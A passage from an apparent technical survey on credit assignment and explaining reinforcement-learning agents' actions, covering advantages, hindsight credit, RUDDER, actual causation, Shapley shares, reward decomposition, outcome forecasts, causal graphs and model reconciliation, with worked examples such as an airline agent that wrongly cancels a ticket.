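A common measure is the advantage, $q^\pi(s,a) - v^\pi(s)$, which is positive if an action is better than the policy's average. In the cancelled ticket example, suppose a run earns 1 for correct service and 0 otherwise, and that after reading the fare rule, the agent writes the wrong note in 10% of runs, all of which fail. When it writes the right note, 90% of runs succeed, and the rest fail for unrelated reasons, such as a booking system outage. The expected return just before the note is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The wrong note has an advantage of 0 − 0.81 = −0.81, and the right note 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09.

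By step 9, the context contains both the wrong note and the customer's confirmation, and the agent always cancels. The expected return is 0 before and after the cancellation, so its advantage is 0. The advantage puts the blame on step 3, which the feature scores for step 9 could not do. The cancellation still caused the customer to lose the seat, and blocking it would have prevented the loss. Its advantage is 0 because the advantage compares an action with what the same policy usually does, and at step 9 this agent always cancels.

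Pignatelli and colleagues use a small example to distinguish credit from value. An agent's first move alone decides whether it will get a reward of 1. After a good first move, the reward is certain, so every later move has a value of 1. But each later move has an advantage of 0, because any other move would have done just as well.

### Credit for training and explanations of one run

An advantage is an average over everything that might follow the action. Suppose the agent writes the right note and the run then fails because of an outage. The note still has an advantage of 0.09, which is correct for training because the right note helps on average. But someone who asks why this run failed needs to know about the outage. Action values concern what would happen if the agent took an action, while an explanation of a particular run concerns what would have happened if the agent had acted differently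 (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020, *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*).

Training can improve a policy even when the credit it assigns in any one run is badly wrong. REINFORCE, a training algorithm from 1992, makes each action more or less likely in proportion to $G_t - v^\pi(s_t)$, the return that followed minus the return expected beforehand. After an unexpected win, it makes every earlier action more likely, including the bad ones. Over many runs these errors cancel out, because bad actions lead to lower returns on average.

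Language model agents pose the same problem on a larger scale when a run of many turns gets only one reward, as in *Self-Credit* (2026). *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, describes it as the shared bottleneck of training models to reason and training them to act, and as harder for agents. One method, from *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), mixes credit for the whole run with credit from comparisons of single steps, in proportions that depend on how improbable the model's own response was at each step. It had the highest average success rates among the methods compared on ALFWorld (household tasks in text) and WebShop (online shopping). This suggests that improbable responses are good places to apply finer credit, but doesn't show that those responses decided how any run ended.

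### Working backwards from the outcome

Older training methods often used time as a stand-in for relevance and gave more credit to actions closer to the reward. That would blame step 9 of the cancelled ticket more than step 3. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, proposed learning relevance from data instead. Let $h(a \mid s, y)$ be the probability that the agent took action $a$ in state $s$, counting only the runs that later reached outcome $y$. By Bayes' rule,

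$$\frac{h(a \mid s, y)}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(y \mid s, a)}{P(y \mid s)}.$$

A ratio above 1 means that the action made reaching $y$ more likely, a ratio below 1 means that it made reaching $y$ less likely, and a ratio of 1 means that it made no difference.

In the ticket example, 19% of runs fail, and the wrong note appears in 10 of every 19 failures, or about 53%. It appears in 10% of all runs, so its ratio for failure is 5.3. No successful run contains it, so its ratio for success is 0. Harutyunyan and colleagues proved that weighting each later reward by its ratio minus 1 gives the advantage, apart from any immediate reward. Here 81% of runs earn a reward of 1, each weighted by −1, so the result is −0.81, as before. A greeting that is equally common in successes and failures would have a ratio of 1 and a weight of 0, so it would get no credit or blame.

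Hindsight credit thus estimates the same average but needs fewer runs when much of the reward has nothing to do with the action. The ratio of 5.3 describes failed runs as a group. Computing it also requires a good estimate of $h$, for which Harutyunyan and colleagues trained a separate predictor. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) avoids that training by adding the outcome to the language model's prompt and using the probability the model then assigns to the action. The resulting ratio is accurate only to the extent that the model's probabilities match the frequencies in real runs. Given that a run failed, the model may also raise the probability of an action that seems a plausible cause but had nothing to do with the failure.

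### Spreading the reward over the steps

In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) replaced the delayed reward with many immediate ones. They trained a recurrent neural network to predict the final return at every step from the run so far, then used the change in the prediction as each step's reward. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026), which reimplements the method, explains that these changes add up to the return predicted for the complete run. In the ticket example, an accurate prediction would fall from 0.81 to 0 when the agent writes the wrong note at step 3 and stay there, so step 3 would get a reward of −0.81 and the later steps would get 0.

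A network that sees the full final state could predict the return from that state alone and ignore the action that caused it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this "explaining away". To avoid it, they gave the network the differences between consecutive states, so that an early action's effect appears in the input only at the step when that effect occurs.

The ideal reward for a step is the difference between two consecutive action values. If the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, it can be divided into two parts:

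$$q^\pi(s_t,a_t) - q^\pi(s_{t-1},a_{t-1}) = \bigl[v^\pi(s_t) - q^\pi(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})\bigr] + \bigl[q^\pi(s_t,a_t) - v^\pi(s_t)\bigr].$$

The last bracket is the advantage of the new action. The bracket before it is how much better or worse than expected the environment's response to the previous action was. If the booking system goes down after the agent has written the right note, the prediction falls from 0.9 to 0, and that step gets −0.9 even though the agent did nothing wrong.

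Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that redistributing the reward this way never changes which policy is best, even if the shares are far from ideal. This makes the method safe for training, but it also means good training results are weak evidence that the shares are right. Across 52 Atari games, RUDDER learned faster than the standard method in 32 and reached higher final scores in 29. In Bowling, it moved the reward from the end of the game to the actions that steered the ball. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warned that it can create spurious rewards and has trouble with very long sequences. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, rank evidence about a step's contribution by strength. They put signals such as estimated returns at the bottom because these reflect only which steps tend to go with success.

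### Skill and luck

Mesnard and colleagues illustrate the problem of luck with an example in which a girl called Alice joins a football game in a new city. She plays badly, but her team wins because her teammate Megan turns out to be excellent. The reward is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the team had an even chance of winning beforehand, so the expected return is 0. REINFORCE would therefore give each of Alice's actions a credit of 1, including her mistakes.

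Alice couldn't have known about Megan at the start, but she knows by the end. If a team with Megan wins 95% of its games, its expected return is 0.9, and Alice's credit falls to 0.1. In general, the method computes

$$G_t - V(s_t, \Phi_t),$$

where $\Phi_t$ is a summary of what happened later in the run. The summary should predict the return well, but given the state, it must contain no information about the action under evaluation. Otherwise the expected return would already include the action's own effect, and the method would put everything down to luck. Mesnard and colleagues enforce this with a second network that tries to guess the action from the summary. Training penalizes the summary to the extent that it helps the guess.

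The counterfactual method was tested on a game in which the agent can pick up a key in one room, then collects ten apples in the next, and then earns 1 point for opening a door if it has the key. In the harder version, chance sets the value of all the apples in a run to either 1 point or 10 points each. Collecting them all therefore earns either 10 or 100 points, which makes the single point for the door hard to detect. A standard method needed about 3 billion steps of experience before it opened the door in 80% of runs, while the counterfactual method learned to do so quickly and consistently. Both methods solved the game when all apples were worth 1 point. In a simpler task, the counterfactual method performed worse when there was very little luck to remove, because its summary was not perfectly independent of the action and it treated some of the agent's own effect as chance.

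This measure comes closer to explaining one run, because it measures how the action did under the circumstances of that run. When judging one action, though, luck also includes randomness in the agent's own later actions. If the airline agent happened not to reread the fare rule between steps 3 and 9, that omission would count as bad luck for step 3. Pignatelli and colleagues compared ten measures of influence and marked only two as causal, including this one. They point out that causal measures are more reliable when circumstances change but much harder to learn than values, which only record what tends to occur together.

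*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) suggests that the separation of skill from luck was incomplete. It describes a test in which an agent's first action takes it to one of two branches. On the skill branch, the agent's last action decides whether it earns 1 or 0. On the luck branch, a coin toss decides, whatever the agent does last. The advantage correctly gives zero credit to the last action on the luck branch, but it gives the same credit for choosing either branch, because an agent that acts at random earns 0.5 on average on both. None of the earlier methods that Li and colleagues tested credited both actions correctly.

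Their own method got both right. It starts from one observed run, replaces some of the actions with draws from a baseline policy and simulates what follows, keeping chance events as they were in the observed run for as long as the situation is the same. It then uses the Shapley formula to divide the change in return among the actions. When training rewards were noisy, it outperformed hindsight credit assignment, RUDDER and Mesnard and colleagues' method, but without noise several rivals did as well or better. It was also the only method that still learned when a task required more than 10 steps in a row to be right. Its performance fell as the chain grew towards 25 steps, and tool-using agents often take hundreds. Replacing actions at random almost always breaks a long chain, so most simulations earn no reward.

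### Actual causation

Philosophers and lawyers use the term "actual causation" when they ask what caused a particular event. Under their basic test, the but-for test, an action caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. In the cancelled ticket example, both the wrong note and the cancellation pass this test. With a correct note the agent would not have promised a refund, and without the cancellation the customer would still have a seat. Step 9 therefore counts as a cause under the but-for test, even though its advantage was zero.

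The but-for test fails when a backup cause would have produced the same result. Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) retell the standard example in *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's aim was just as good, so the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, and under the test her throw doesn't count as a cause. Philosophers call this pre-emption. Applying the test to sets of actions helps only partly, because the smallest set of actions whose absence would have saved the bottle contains both throws, so Billy shares the blame even though his rock didn't hit the bottle.

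Joint causes are also a problem for this test. If either of two mistakes was enough to ruin a run, correcting only one doesn't change the outcome, so neither passes the test alone. If the run failed only because of both, correcting either one prevents the failure, so each passes in full, and the result doesn't show that they depended on each other.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a remedy in several versions. The latest, from 2015, lets the person applying the test keep some other facts as they actually were, such as the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. The bottle then survives if Suzy doesn't throw, so her throw is a cause.

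The same problem arises when a single agent acts repeatedly. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) describes an assassin who has two chances to poison someone's water and uses the second only if the water is still clean. The assassin poisons it at the first chance, and the victim dies. The poisoning fails the but-for test because the assassin would otherwise have poisoned the water later. The Halpern–Pearl definition identifies the poisoning as the cause because it holds the assassin's later inaction fixed. A software agent with a persistent misunderstanding is similar, since it may repeat an error soon after someone corrects it.

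### Agents that react to one another

Triantafyllou and colleagues also found a case in which the Halpern–Pearl definition gives a strange result. A bodyguard can put an antidote in the victim's water or in the wine. The assassin sees the bodyguard choose the water, poisons the wine, and the victim dies. If the poison stays in the wine, moving the antidote there saves the victim, so the definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause. But choosing the wine would not have prevented the death, because the assassin would then have poisoned the water.

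Their own definition starts with a smallest set of changed actions that would have averted the outcome. An action in that set is part of the cause if the agent would have had the same information when acting in the imagined run as in the real one. Otherwise, it is only a background condition. In the bodyguard's case, changing the assassin's choice is enough, so that choice is the sole cause. For the assassin with two chances, the poisoning is the cause and the later inaction is a background condition.

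Researchers can turn such causes into degrees of responsibility. For each cause, a formula by Hana Chockler and Halpern divides the number of the agent's actions in it by the total number of actions that would have to change, including background conditions. The agent's degree of responsibility is the highest result over all causes. The assassin who would have tried again gets 1/2, because two actions would have to change, so he is held less responsible than an assassin with no backup plan, who gets 1. Triantafyllou and colleagues fixed this by leaving an agent's own background conditions out of the count, which gives 1 in both cases.

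To see how often the definitions disagree, they simulated a card game in which two teams of two players bid cards for a prize in each round. For each deck size from four to eight cards, they analysed 50 games that the team under study had failed to win. With six cards, the team's two agents made 12 choices per game. In at least half of these games, the Halpern–Pearl definition counted two or more choices as parts of a cause even though the agent would have had different information, and the but-for test did so for three or more. In the most affected games, correcting such errors changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by a total of 50–112%, depending on the formula.

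Under the new definition, one five-card game that ended in a 0–0 draw had 19 different combinations of causes and changes that would have let the agents win. Even a small game can have far more causes than a reader would want in an explanation. The error rates depend on conditions that Triantafyllou and colleagues proposed, so they are evidence that the definitions often disagree, but not of which one matches people's judgements. The analysis also assumed full knowledge of the agents' policies and of every chance event. Triantafyllou and Radanovic later developed a faster search for causes. They found that when the chance events can't be recovered from the record, a good estimate of responsibility may be impossible even with unlimited computing power.

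### Two mistakes that cause a failure only together

Suppose an agent drafts a payment and then reviews it. The wrong amount goes out only if the draft is wrong and the review is careless. In one run, both happened. If the agent did either step afresh, it would go wrong with probability 0.3, independently of the other. Let $v(S)$ be the probability of failure when the steps in $S$ stay as they were and the agent redraws the rest:

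$$v(\text{both}) = 1, \qquad v(\text{draft}) = v(\text{review}) = 0.3, \qquad v(\text{neither}) = 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09.$$

The Shapley value averages what the draft adds over the two possible orders. If the draft comes first, holding it as it was raises the probability of failure from 0.09 to 0.3. If the review is already in place, holding the draft raises it from 0.3 to 1. The draft's share is therefore

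$$\phi_{\text{draft}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(0.3 - 0.09) + (1 - 0.3)\bigr] = 0.455.$$

The review gets the same share, and the two shares add up to 0.91, which is the difference between certain failure (a probability of 1) and the 0.09 probability of failure under the agent's ordinary behaviour.

Changing one step at a time gives different numbers. Keeping the careless review and redrawing the draft lowers the probability of failure from 1 to 0.3, an effect of 0.7. Keeping the wrong draft and redrawing the review also has an effect of 0.7. The two effects sum to 1.4, which is more than the total effect to be explained, because both count the cases in which either change alone would have prevented the failure.

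The advantage splits the same 0.91 between the two steps according to their order. The expected return is 0.91 before the draft, 0.7 after the wrong draft and 0 after the careless review. The draft therefore has an advantage of −0.21 and the review −0.7. An accurate version of RUDDER would give the same figures. The review gets more than three times as much blame only because it came later, when the run could still have succeeded but depended entirely on the review.

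The numbers differ considerably if either mistake alone is enough to cause failure. Suppose the agent enters an account number and an amount, gets both wrong, and would get each wrong with probability 0.3 on a fresh attempt. Redrawing both steps would give a failure probability of 0.51.

| What the number measures for each step | Failure needs both mistakes | Either mistake is enough |
|---|---|---|
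| Effect of redrawing it while the other stays as it was | 0.7 | 0 |
| Effect of its mistake when the agent redraws the other | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Shapley share | 0.455 | 0.245 |
| Total for the two Shapley shares | 0.91 | 0.49 |

The top row shows an engineer how much redoing a single step would have helped in this run. It also shows why the but-for test misses both mistakes in the right-hand column. The next row shows how dangerous a mistake is when the rest of the run is left to chance. The Shapley share divides the excess risk between the two steps when there is no reason to single out either one.

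Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, tested software that reruns language model agents on a simulated failure that occurs only when both mistakes are made. The software estimated the mistakes' shares of the blame at 0.44 and 0.45, and the share of a third step that had no influence at about 0. The shares summed to 0.909, against a true value of 0.91. This confirms that sampling can recover the shares in a small simulation with a known answer.

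### Fair shares and causes

A serious objection to such shares is that they divide a total fairly but do not identify causes. A share of 0.455 does not mean that the wrong draft caused 45.5% of the failure, since the failure would not have happened without it. The share also does not predict how much a repair would help. Redrawing the draft would lower the probability of failure by 0.7, and correcting it would lower it by 1. Shapley's conditions require the shares to add up to the total, but the effects of separate causes need not.

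Li and colleagues offer a partial answer. They proved that their shares meet several conditions for causal credit. For example, an action gets a nonzero share if it affected the outcome and zero otherwise. The formula's inputs are also causal, because every failure probability in it comes from an intervention. But the equal split between draft and review comes from Shapley's symmetry condition.

The shares also depend on what replaces the original action. Li and colleagues computed them for a simulated robot that had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in 13 steps. Nearly every step got a similar share when random behaviour replaced the original actions. When the replacement was a policy that always walked straight towards the goal, the steps after the door got almost nothing, because that policy would have taken them anyway.

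This matters most for habitual mistakes. Suppose 90% of the payment agent's reviews are careless, rather than 30%. Redrawing the review then rarely changes it, so the review's share drops to 0.065, while the draft's rises to 0.665. A mistake gets less blame the more often the agent makes it, just as the cancellation at step 9 had an advantage of zero because the agent always cancelled. Yet a reliable review would have stopped this and every other wrong payment.

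## How can an explanation show what an action is expected to lead to?

People often explain their actions by saying what they want to happen. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) cites the psychologist Bertram Malle's estimate that around 70% of everyday explanations refer to intentions. Many agents trained by reward have a rough counterpart to intentions in their estimates of the return from each action. But each estimate is a single number, such as 3.5, that doesn't show which rewards it includes, when they should arrive or what has to happen first. Several methods try to recover this information.

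An explanation can report what the agent itself expects, meaning the estimate it uses to choose its actions, or it can report a forecast made by someone else. Yau and colleagues compared the two in blackjack, where a player draws cards to get close to 21 without going over. They trained one agent well and another on a small, fixed set of past games, then simulated how each would play from a hand worth 7. During training, they also kept a "belief map" of how often the agent expected to reach each later state when it estimated values. The poorly trained agent's map showed that it overestimated its chance of going over 21, which is why it stopped drawing too early. A simulation can show that an agent stops early, but not the overestimate that causes it to stop.

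Yau and colleagues also proved that the finished value estimates are not always enough to recover this record of expected visits. If two routes both end in a reward of 2, the starting state has a value of 2 whichever route the agent expected to take. The record therefore has to be built during training. For agents that store their values in a table, multiplying the expected visits in the belief map by the rewards gives exactly the agent's own value estimates, but this is not guaranteed for agents that use neural networks.

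### Which rewards the agent expects

Many reward functions are sums of several parts, such as a bonus for arriving and a penalty for crashing. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, train the agent to estimate a separate value $Q_c$ for each type of reward $c$. The value of an action is then

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a).$$

In an invented example, a delivery robot can cross a busy road or take a longer route over a footbridge. It chooses the footbridge, which has a value of 5, compared with 1 for the road.

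| Type of reward | Footbridge | Road | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery bonus | 18 | 13 | +5 |
| Collisions | −1 | −7 | +6 |
| Noise | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| Energy | −9 | −2 | −7 |
| Lateness | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Total | 5 | 1 | +4 |

As the last column shows, the robot uses more energy and arrives slightly later in exchange for fewer collisions and a better chance of delivering the parcel.

With ten or more types of reward, such a column becomes hard to read, so Juozapaitis and colleagues define a minimal sufficient explanation. It starts with the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. The disadvantages add up to 8, so collisions (6) and delivery (5) are enough, and noise can be left out. It then adds the smallest set of disadvantages that shows why each of those advantages was needed. Without the delivery advantage, the collision advantage of 6 would not have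 outweighed the energy disadvantage of 7, so the explanation includes energy and omits lateness.

How the agent learns these values affects what they mean. An earlier method, the Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), trains each component as if the agent will pursue only that type of reward from then on. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested it in a small grid with gold bars worth 10 and a treasure worth 15 that ends the run. In the cell just below the treasure, the HRA agent kept walking into a wall until the run ended. Its component values showed why. The gold component's value included the reward for fetching the gold after the next move, and the treasure component's value included the reward for taking the treasure. Walking into the wall left both rewards available, while taking the treasure would have ended the run without the gold.

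These values were wrong as forecasts, since the agent collected neither reward. But they correctly explained why the agent stayed where it was, because it chose its actions by adding them up. Juozapaitis and colleagues' own method instead trains every component on the action that is best overall. They proved that, for agents that store their values in a table, the components then converge to the rewards the agent will actually collect.

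The decomposition also exposed faults in an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. Close to the ground, its choices depended mostly on small rewards for low speed and closeness to the landing pad, which the designers had added to speed up learning. The penalty for crashing had hardly any influence. In the HRA version, some components that could only be penalties had large positive values. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to the optimizer, whose small early errors had grown during training. The total value would probably have hidden the problem.

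Reward decomposition requires someone to know how the reward divides into meaningful parts, and the agent must learn the parts separately. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the approach to actor-critic agents, in which one network picks the actions and a second one estimates their value. The components are then parts of the second network's estimates, which shape the policy in training but don't directly choose the action. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, prefer decomposed values to saliency maps because the values are part of how the agent decides. In their user studies, the values helped people identify an agent's priorities. But they trained their agents with the Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), so anyone who read the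 values as a forecast could have been misled.

### When the agent expects them

An action's value can also be split into the discounted reward expected at each time step. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, flying up has a value of 3.26 and flying down 3.52. The discounted rewards by step are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 3.26 for flying up, and 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81 for flying down. Both routes earn 4 points before discounting, and the drone prefers the coins only because most of them come sooner.

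Towers and colleagues changed the agent's value network so that it outputs the next $N$ expected rewards and one number for all expected rewards after that. The agent uses the sum of these numbers to choose an action, so the explanation shows the agent's own expectation. They could retrain existing Atari agents this way with little loss of performance. For runs of hundreds or thousands of steps, the network would need too many outputs, so they grouped several steps into one output and lost some detail about timing.

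Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, apply the idea to any outcome a user cares about. If $o$ is a function that measures the outcome of a step, the expected future outcome $h$ steps after taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$O_h^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[o(s_h, a_h, s_{h+1}) \mid s_0 = s,\, a_0 = a,\, \pi\bigr].$$

If $o$ is the reward, the discounted sum of these terms is the ordinary action value:

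$$q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{h=0}^{\infty} \gamma^h\, O_h^\pi(s,a).$$

If $o$ is 1 when some event happens and 0 otherwise, $O_h^\pi$ is the probability of that event at step $h$. A separate model for each event learns the expected discounted total of $o$ over the next 1, 2, 3 and more steps, up to a fixed horizon. Subtracting each total from the next and undoing the discount gives the probability for a single step. The model can also learn about actions that the agent's policy would not choose, so actions can be compared.

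Ruggeri and colleagues tested this on a simulated taxi that has to collect a passenger without running out of fuel. Each attempted move uses one unit of fuel, and one move in ten fails because of traffic. With 10 units of fuel, the taxi would most likely collect the passenger at step 4 or 5 and arrive at step 9 or 10. With 9 units, it would probably refuel first and not reach the passenger until about step 18. The forecasts revealed this threshold in the policy, which its values alone would not show. Even with 10 units, they gave some probability of refuelling, because early traffic could leave the taxi short of fuel.

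In another state, the taxi went south rather than east. Going south would probably deliver the passenger by step 7, but the taxi had a probability of about 0.5 of running out of fuel at step 6. Going east would take it to the petrol station first. The forecasts showed that the risk of running out was similar either way, and that the policy chose south because the rewards came sooner and the trip cost less.

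This environment was small enough for Ruggeri and colleagues to calculate the true probabilities for comparison. The mean squared error was below 0.001 for every event, and they concluded that the explanations were reliable. But the maximum error for each event, averaged over ten training runs, ranged from 0.12 to 0.78, which is large for a probability. For five of the six events, the maximum error was higher for actions the policy had not chosen, and an answer to "why not?" depends on those actions. Ruggeri and colleagues leave measuring the explanations' uncertainty to future work.

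The models that make these forecasts are separate from the values the taxi uses to choose its actions, so the forecasts can differ from what the taxi expects. If the taxi wrongly expected a long queue at the petrol station, an accurate model would still predict what really happens there, and the explanation would not show the taxi's mistake.

An expected consequence of an action is also not necessarily its purpose. The taxi's forecast includes traffic, which the policy does nothing to cause. To distinguish the two, *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes that an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good had it also been guaranteed to bring about that outcome. Suppose a robot surgeon operates and the patient dies. Guaranteeing that the patient would also die without surgery wouldn't make withholding surgery as good a choice as operating, so the surgeon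 did not intend the death. Making this distinction requires information about what the agent values, not just a list of probabilities.

### How one thing leads to another

Rewards and probabilities don't show the causal steps between an action and its outcome. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) represents these steps in an action influence model, a causal graph whose nodes are features of the situation and whose edges are labelled with actions. An edge from one feature to another means that the first affects the second when the agent takes that edge's action.

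The main example is an agent that plays a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with nine features and four actions. The number of workers affects the number of supply depots when the agent builds a depot. Depots and barracks affect army size when the agent trains marines. Army size affects how many enemy units and buildings the army destroys, and destroying them earns the reward.

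To answer "Why did you build a supply depot?", the software starts at the feature the action changes and follows the edges until it reaches the reward. The chain runs from depots to army size to destroyed units and buildings. For longer chains, the answer includes only the action's immediate effect and the goal it serves.

Answering "Why didn't you build barracks?" requires a second chain, from barracks to army size to the same rewards. The software uses equations attached to the graph to work out a situation in which barracks would have been the right choice. In Madumal and colleagues' example, that situation has three supply depots, while the agent has only one. The answer includes only the difference between the two situations: the agent built a depot because it needed more of them to reach its goal of destroying the enemy's units and buildings.

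A person must draw the graph in advance, but the software learns the equations from the agent's recorded experience. Madumal and colleagues tested the equations by using them to predict the agent's next action in six environments. The most accurate equations were right about 95% of the time in StarCraft but only 57% of the time for a two-legged walking robot, whose continuous movements the method can't handle well. People who saw the causal explanations also predicted the StarCraft agent's actions better than people who saw none.

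The prediction rule assumes that the agent will do whatever would most improve its situation. That works for a competent agent but makes a bad one look better than it is, because the software would give a sensible reason for an action the agent took by mistake. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which extends the method, acknowledges the problem. The equations describe the environment rather than the policy, so they explain why an action would be a good idea but not why the agent chose it.

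### What an action makes possible

Some actions are useful mainly because they allow others. In StarCraft, the agent can't train marines until it has built barracks. *Distal Explanations* calls the later action, training marines, the distal action. Psychologists call the underlying pattern an opportunity chain, in which one event enables a second and the second causes a third. For example, a storm makes an accident possible by leaving water on the road, and the water freezes overnight into ice that causes a driver to slip.

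The extension grew out of an experiment in which 30 people watched StarCraft agents and wrote 240 explanations of what the agents were doing. References to future actions were the third most common element, after the agent's actions and the features of the game. One participant wrote that the agent would want barracks so that it could train soldiers and attack.

A distal explanation combines three sources. The first is a surrogate policy, here a small decision tree trained to imitate the agent's choices, which replaces the equations as the source of reasons. The second is a recurrent neural network that predicts the distal action from the states and actions so far. The third is the hand-drawn graph, which supplies the goal and removes features and distal actions that aren't on the relevant causal chain. If someone asks why the agent trained marines instead of building barracks, the answer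 is that its army is still too small, that more marines will enable an attack, and that the attack will destroy enemy units and buildings.

The decision tree predicted the agent's next action better than the earlier equations in all six environments. Accuracy rose from about 95% to 97% in StarCraft and from 57% to 68% for the walking robot. This brings the explanation closer to what the agent does, but the tree can match the agent's choice while relying on different features, especially when several features change together. Similarly, the recurrent network learns which actions tend to follow others, so the claim that one action *enables* another still rests on the graph that a person drew.

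### Correcting the listener's picture of the task

The methods above work out an action's consequences without considering what the listener already knows. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) criticize such explanations as a "soliloquy". In automated planning, a plan can look wrong just because the listener understands the task differently. Their method, model reconciliation, searches for the smallest correction to the listener's understanding that makes the plan look like the best one available.

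One example is Fetch, a robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may fall over. To carry a block to another place, it picks up the block, tucks in its arm, moves and puts the block down. To an observer who doesn't know about the risk of falling, three of these four actions seem to be enough. The explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm. Once the observer knows this, they can see that the four-step plan is the shortest one that works.

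Both pictures take the form of a planning model $\mathcal{M}$, which lists the starting state, the goal, and the conditions, effects and cost of every action. If $\pi^*$ is the robot's best plan and $\widehat{\mathcal{M}}$ is the listener's model after the correction, the explanation is complete when

$$C(\pi^*, \widehat{\mathcal{M}}) = C^*_{\widehat{\mathcal{M}}}.$$

The left side is the cost of the robot's plan in the corrected model, and the right side is the cost of the best plan in that model. The software tries corrections one at a time, each bringing the model closer to the robot's, and searches for the smallest set that meets this condition.

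The shortest explanation may stop working once the observer learns more. The Fetch observer still doesn't know that moving also requires a lowered torso, or that tucking the arm lowers the torso automatically. If the observer later learns only that the torso must be lowered, the plan will seem to lack a step for lowering it. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no further correction can undo it. For Fetch, a monotonic explanation would also include the fact that tucking the arm lowers the torso. There may also be several shortest explanations, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that users value some more than others even when they are equivalent in theory.

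The hardest requirement is a model of the listener. Chakraborti and colleagues assumed that the robot already had this model, in the same formal language as its own, and that the listener could plan as well as the robot. *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) more realistically assumes that an agent generally can't know the observer's model and has to estimate it. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) instead lets users ask contrastive questions that add constraints to the planning problem. For example, a Fetch user might ask for a plan that keeps the arm extended.

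Model reconciliation does show what the agent expected, because the planner used the same model to make its plan. This is useful even when the model is wrong. Suppose the airline agent that cancelled the ticket had been a planner, and a supervisor asked why it did so. The smallest correction that makes the cancellation look sensible is "the ticket is refundable". A supervisor who knows the fare rule would see that the agent was mistaken, but a customer who doesn't know the rule would probably accept the explanation and be misled. Chakraborti and colleagues allow for this by letting the listener dispute a correction and change the robot's model instead.

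Model reconciliation involves comparing the agent's model of the task with the listener's, but most agents trained by reward have no explicit model to compare. Baier and colleagues note that very little work has adapted model reconciliation to these agents.

### Language models as a source of the missing pieces

Language models can now attempt much of the work that these methods leave to people. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses five copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, each with different instructions, to answer questions about a trained agent. One copy picks a suitable explanation method. A second writes any code the method needs, a third checks the code and a fourth helps repair it. The fifth describes the resulting charts in words.

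To answer questions about expected consequences, the system splits a value both by reward component and by time. The code-writing model reads the program that computes the reward and rewrites it to return each component separately, so nobody has to define the components by hand. The system then simulates the environment from the current state and records when each component arrives. Kim and colleagues chose simulation because it works on a finished agent, whereas the methods of Towers and colleagues and of Ruggeri and colleagues require extra training.

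An explanation system was tested on an agent that controls two pumps to keep the water in two of four connected tanks at set levels. GPT-4.1 chose the right type of explanation for 97.5% of 90 test questions when its instructions included a few examples, and for 96.6% without them. In one case, the explanation showed that the agent first corrected the level in the second tank and only later brought both tanks to their targets.

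The reward was easy to divide because the original formula was already a sum of three terms, one for each tank's error and one for abrupt changes to the pumps. A reward given as a single score by a human or another model would have no such terms to separate. Kim and colleagues judged the written explanations themselves and did not test them on users. The model that writes the explanations also receives a description of the tanks, so a plausible explanation of the agent's action may come partly from that description rather than from the agent.

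The forecast also comes from the simulator rather than from the agent's own estimates. It shows what will happen if the agent keeps following its policy, provided the simulator is accurate. If the agent had learned to overestimate the cost of changing the pumps, the simulation would show it reacting slowly, but the charts would show the true cost rather than the overestimate that caused the delay.

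## What does "what if" mean when one change alters everything after it?

A forecast describes where an agent's action is likely to lead. After a bad result, people also ask what would have had to be different to avoid it. For classifiers, a common answer is a counterfactual explanation. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed these explanations to help people understand and contest automated decisions without seeing inside the system. In the paper's example, a bank refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and explains that it would have offered the loan if their income had been £45,000.

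The explanation names an input $x'$ that is as close as possible to the real input $x$ but gets the desired output $y'$. The search for it minimizes

$$\lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x').$$

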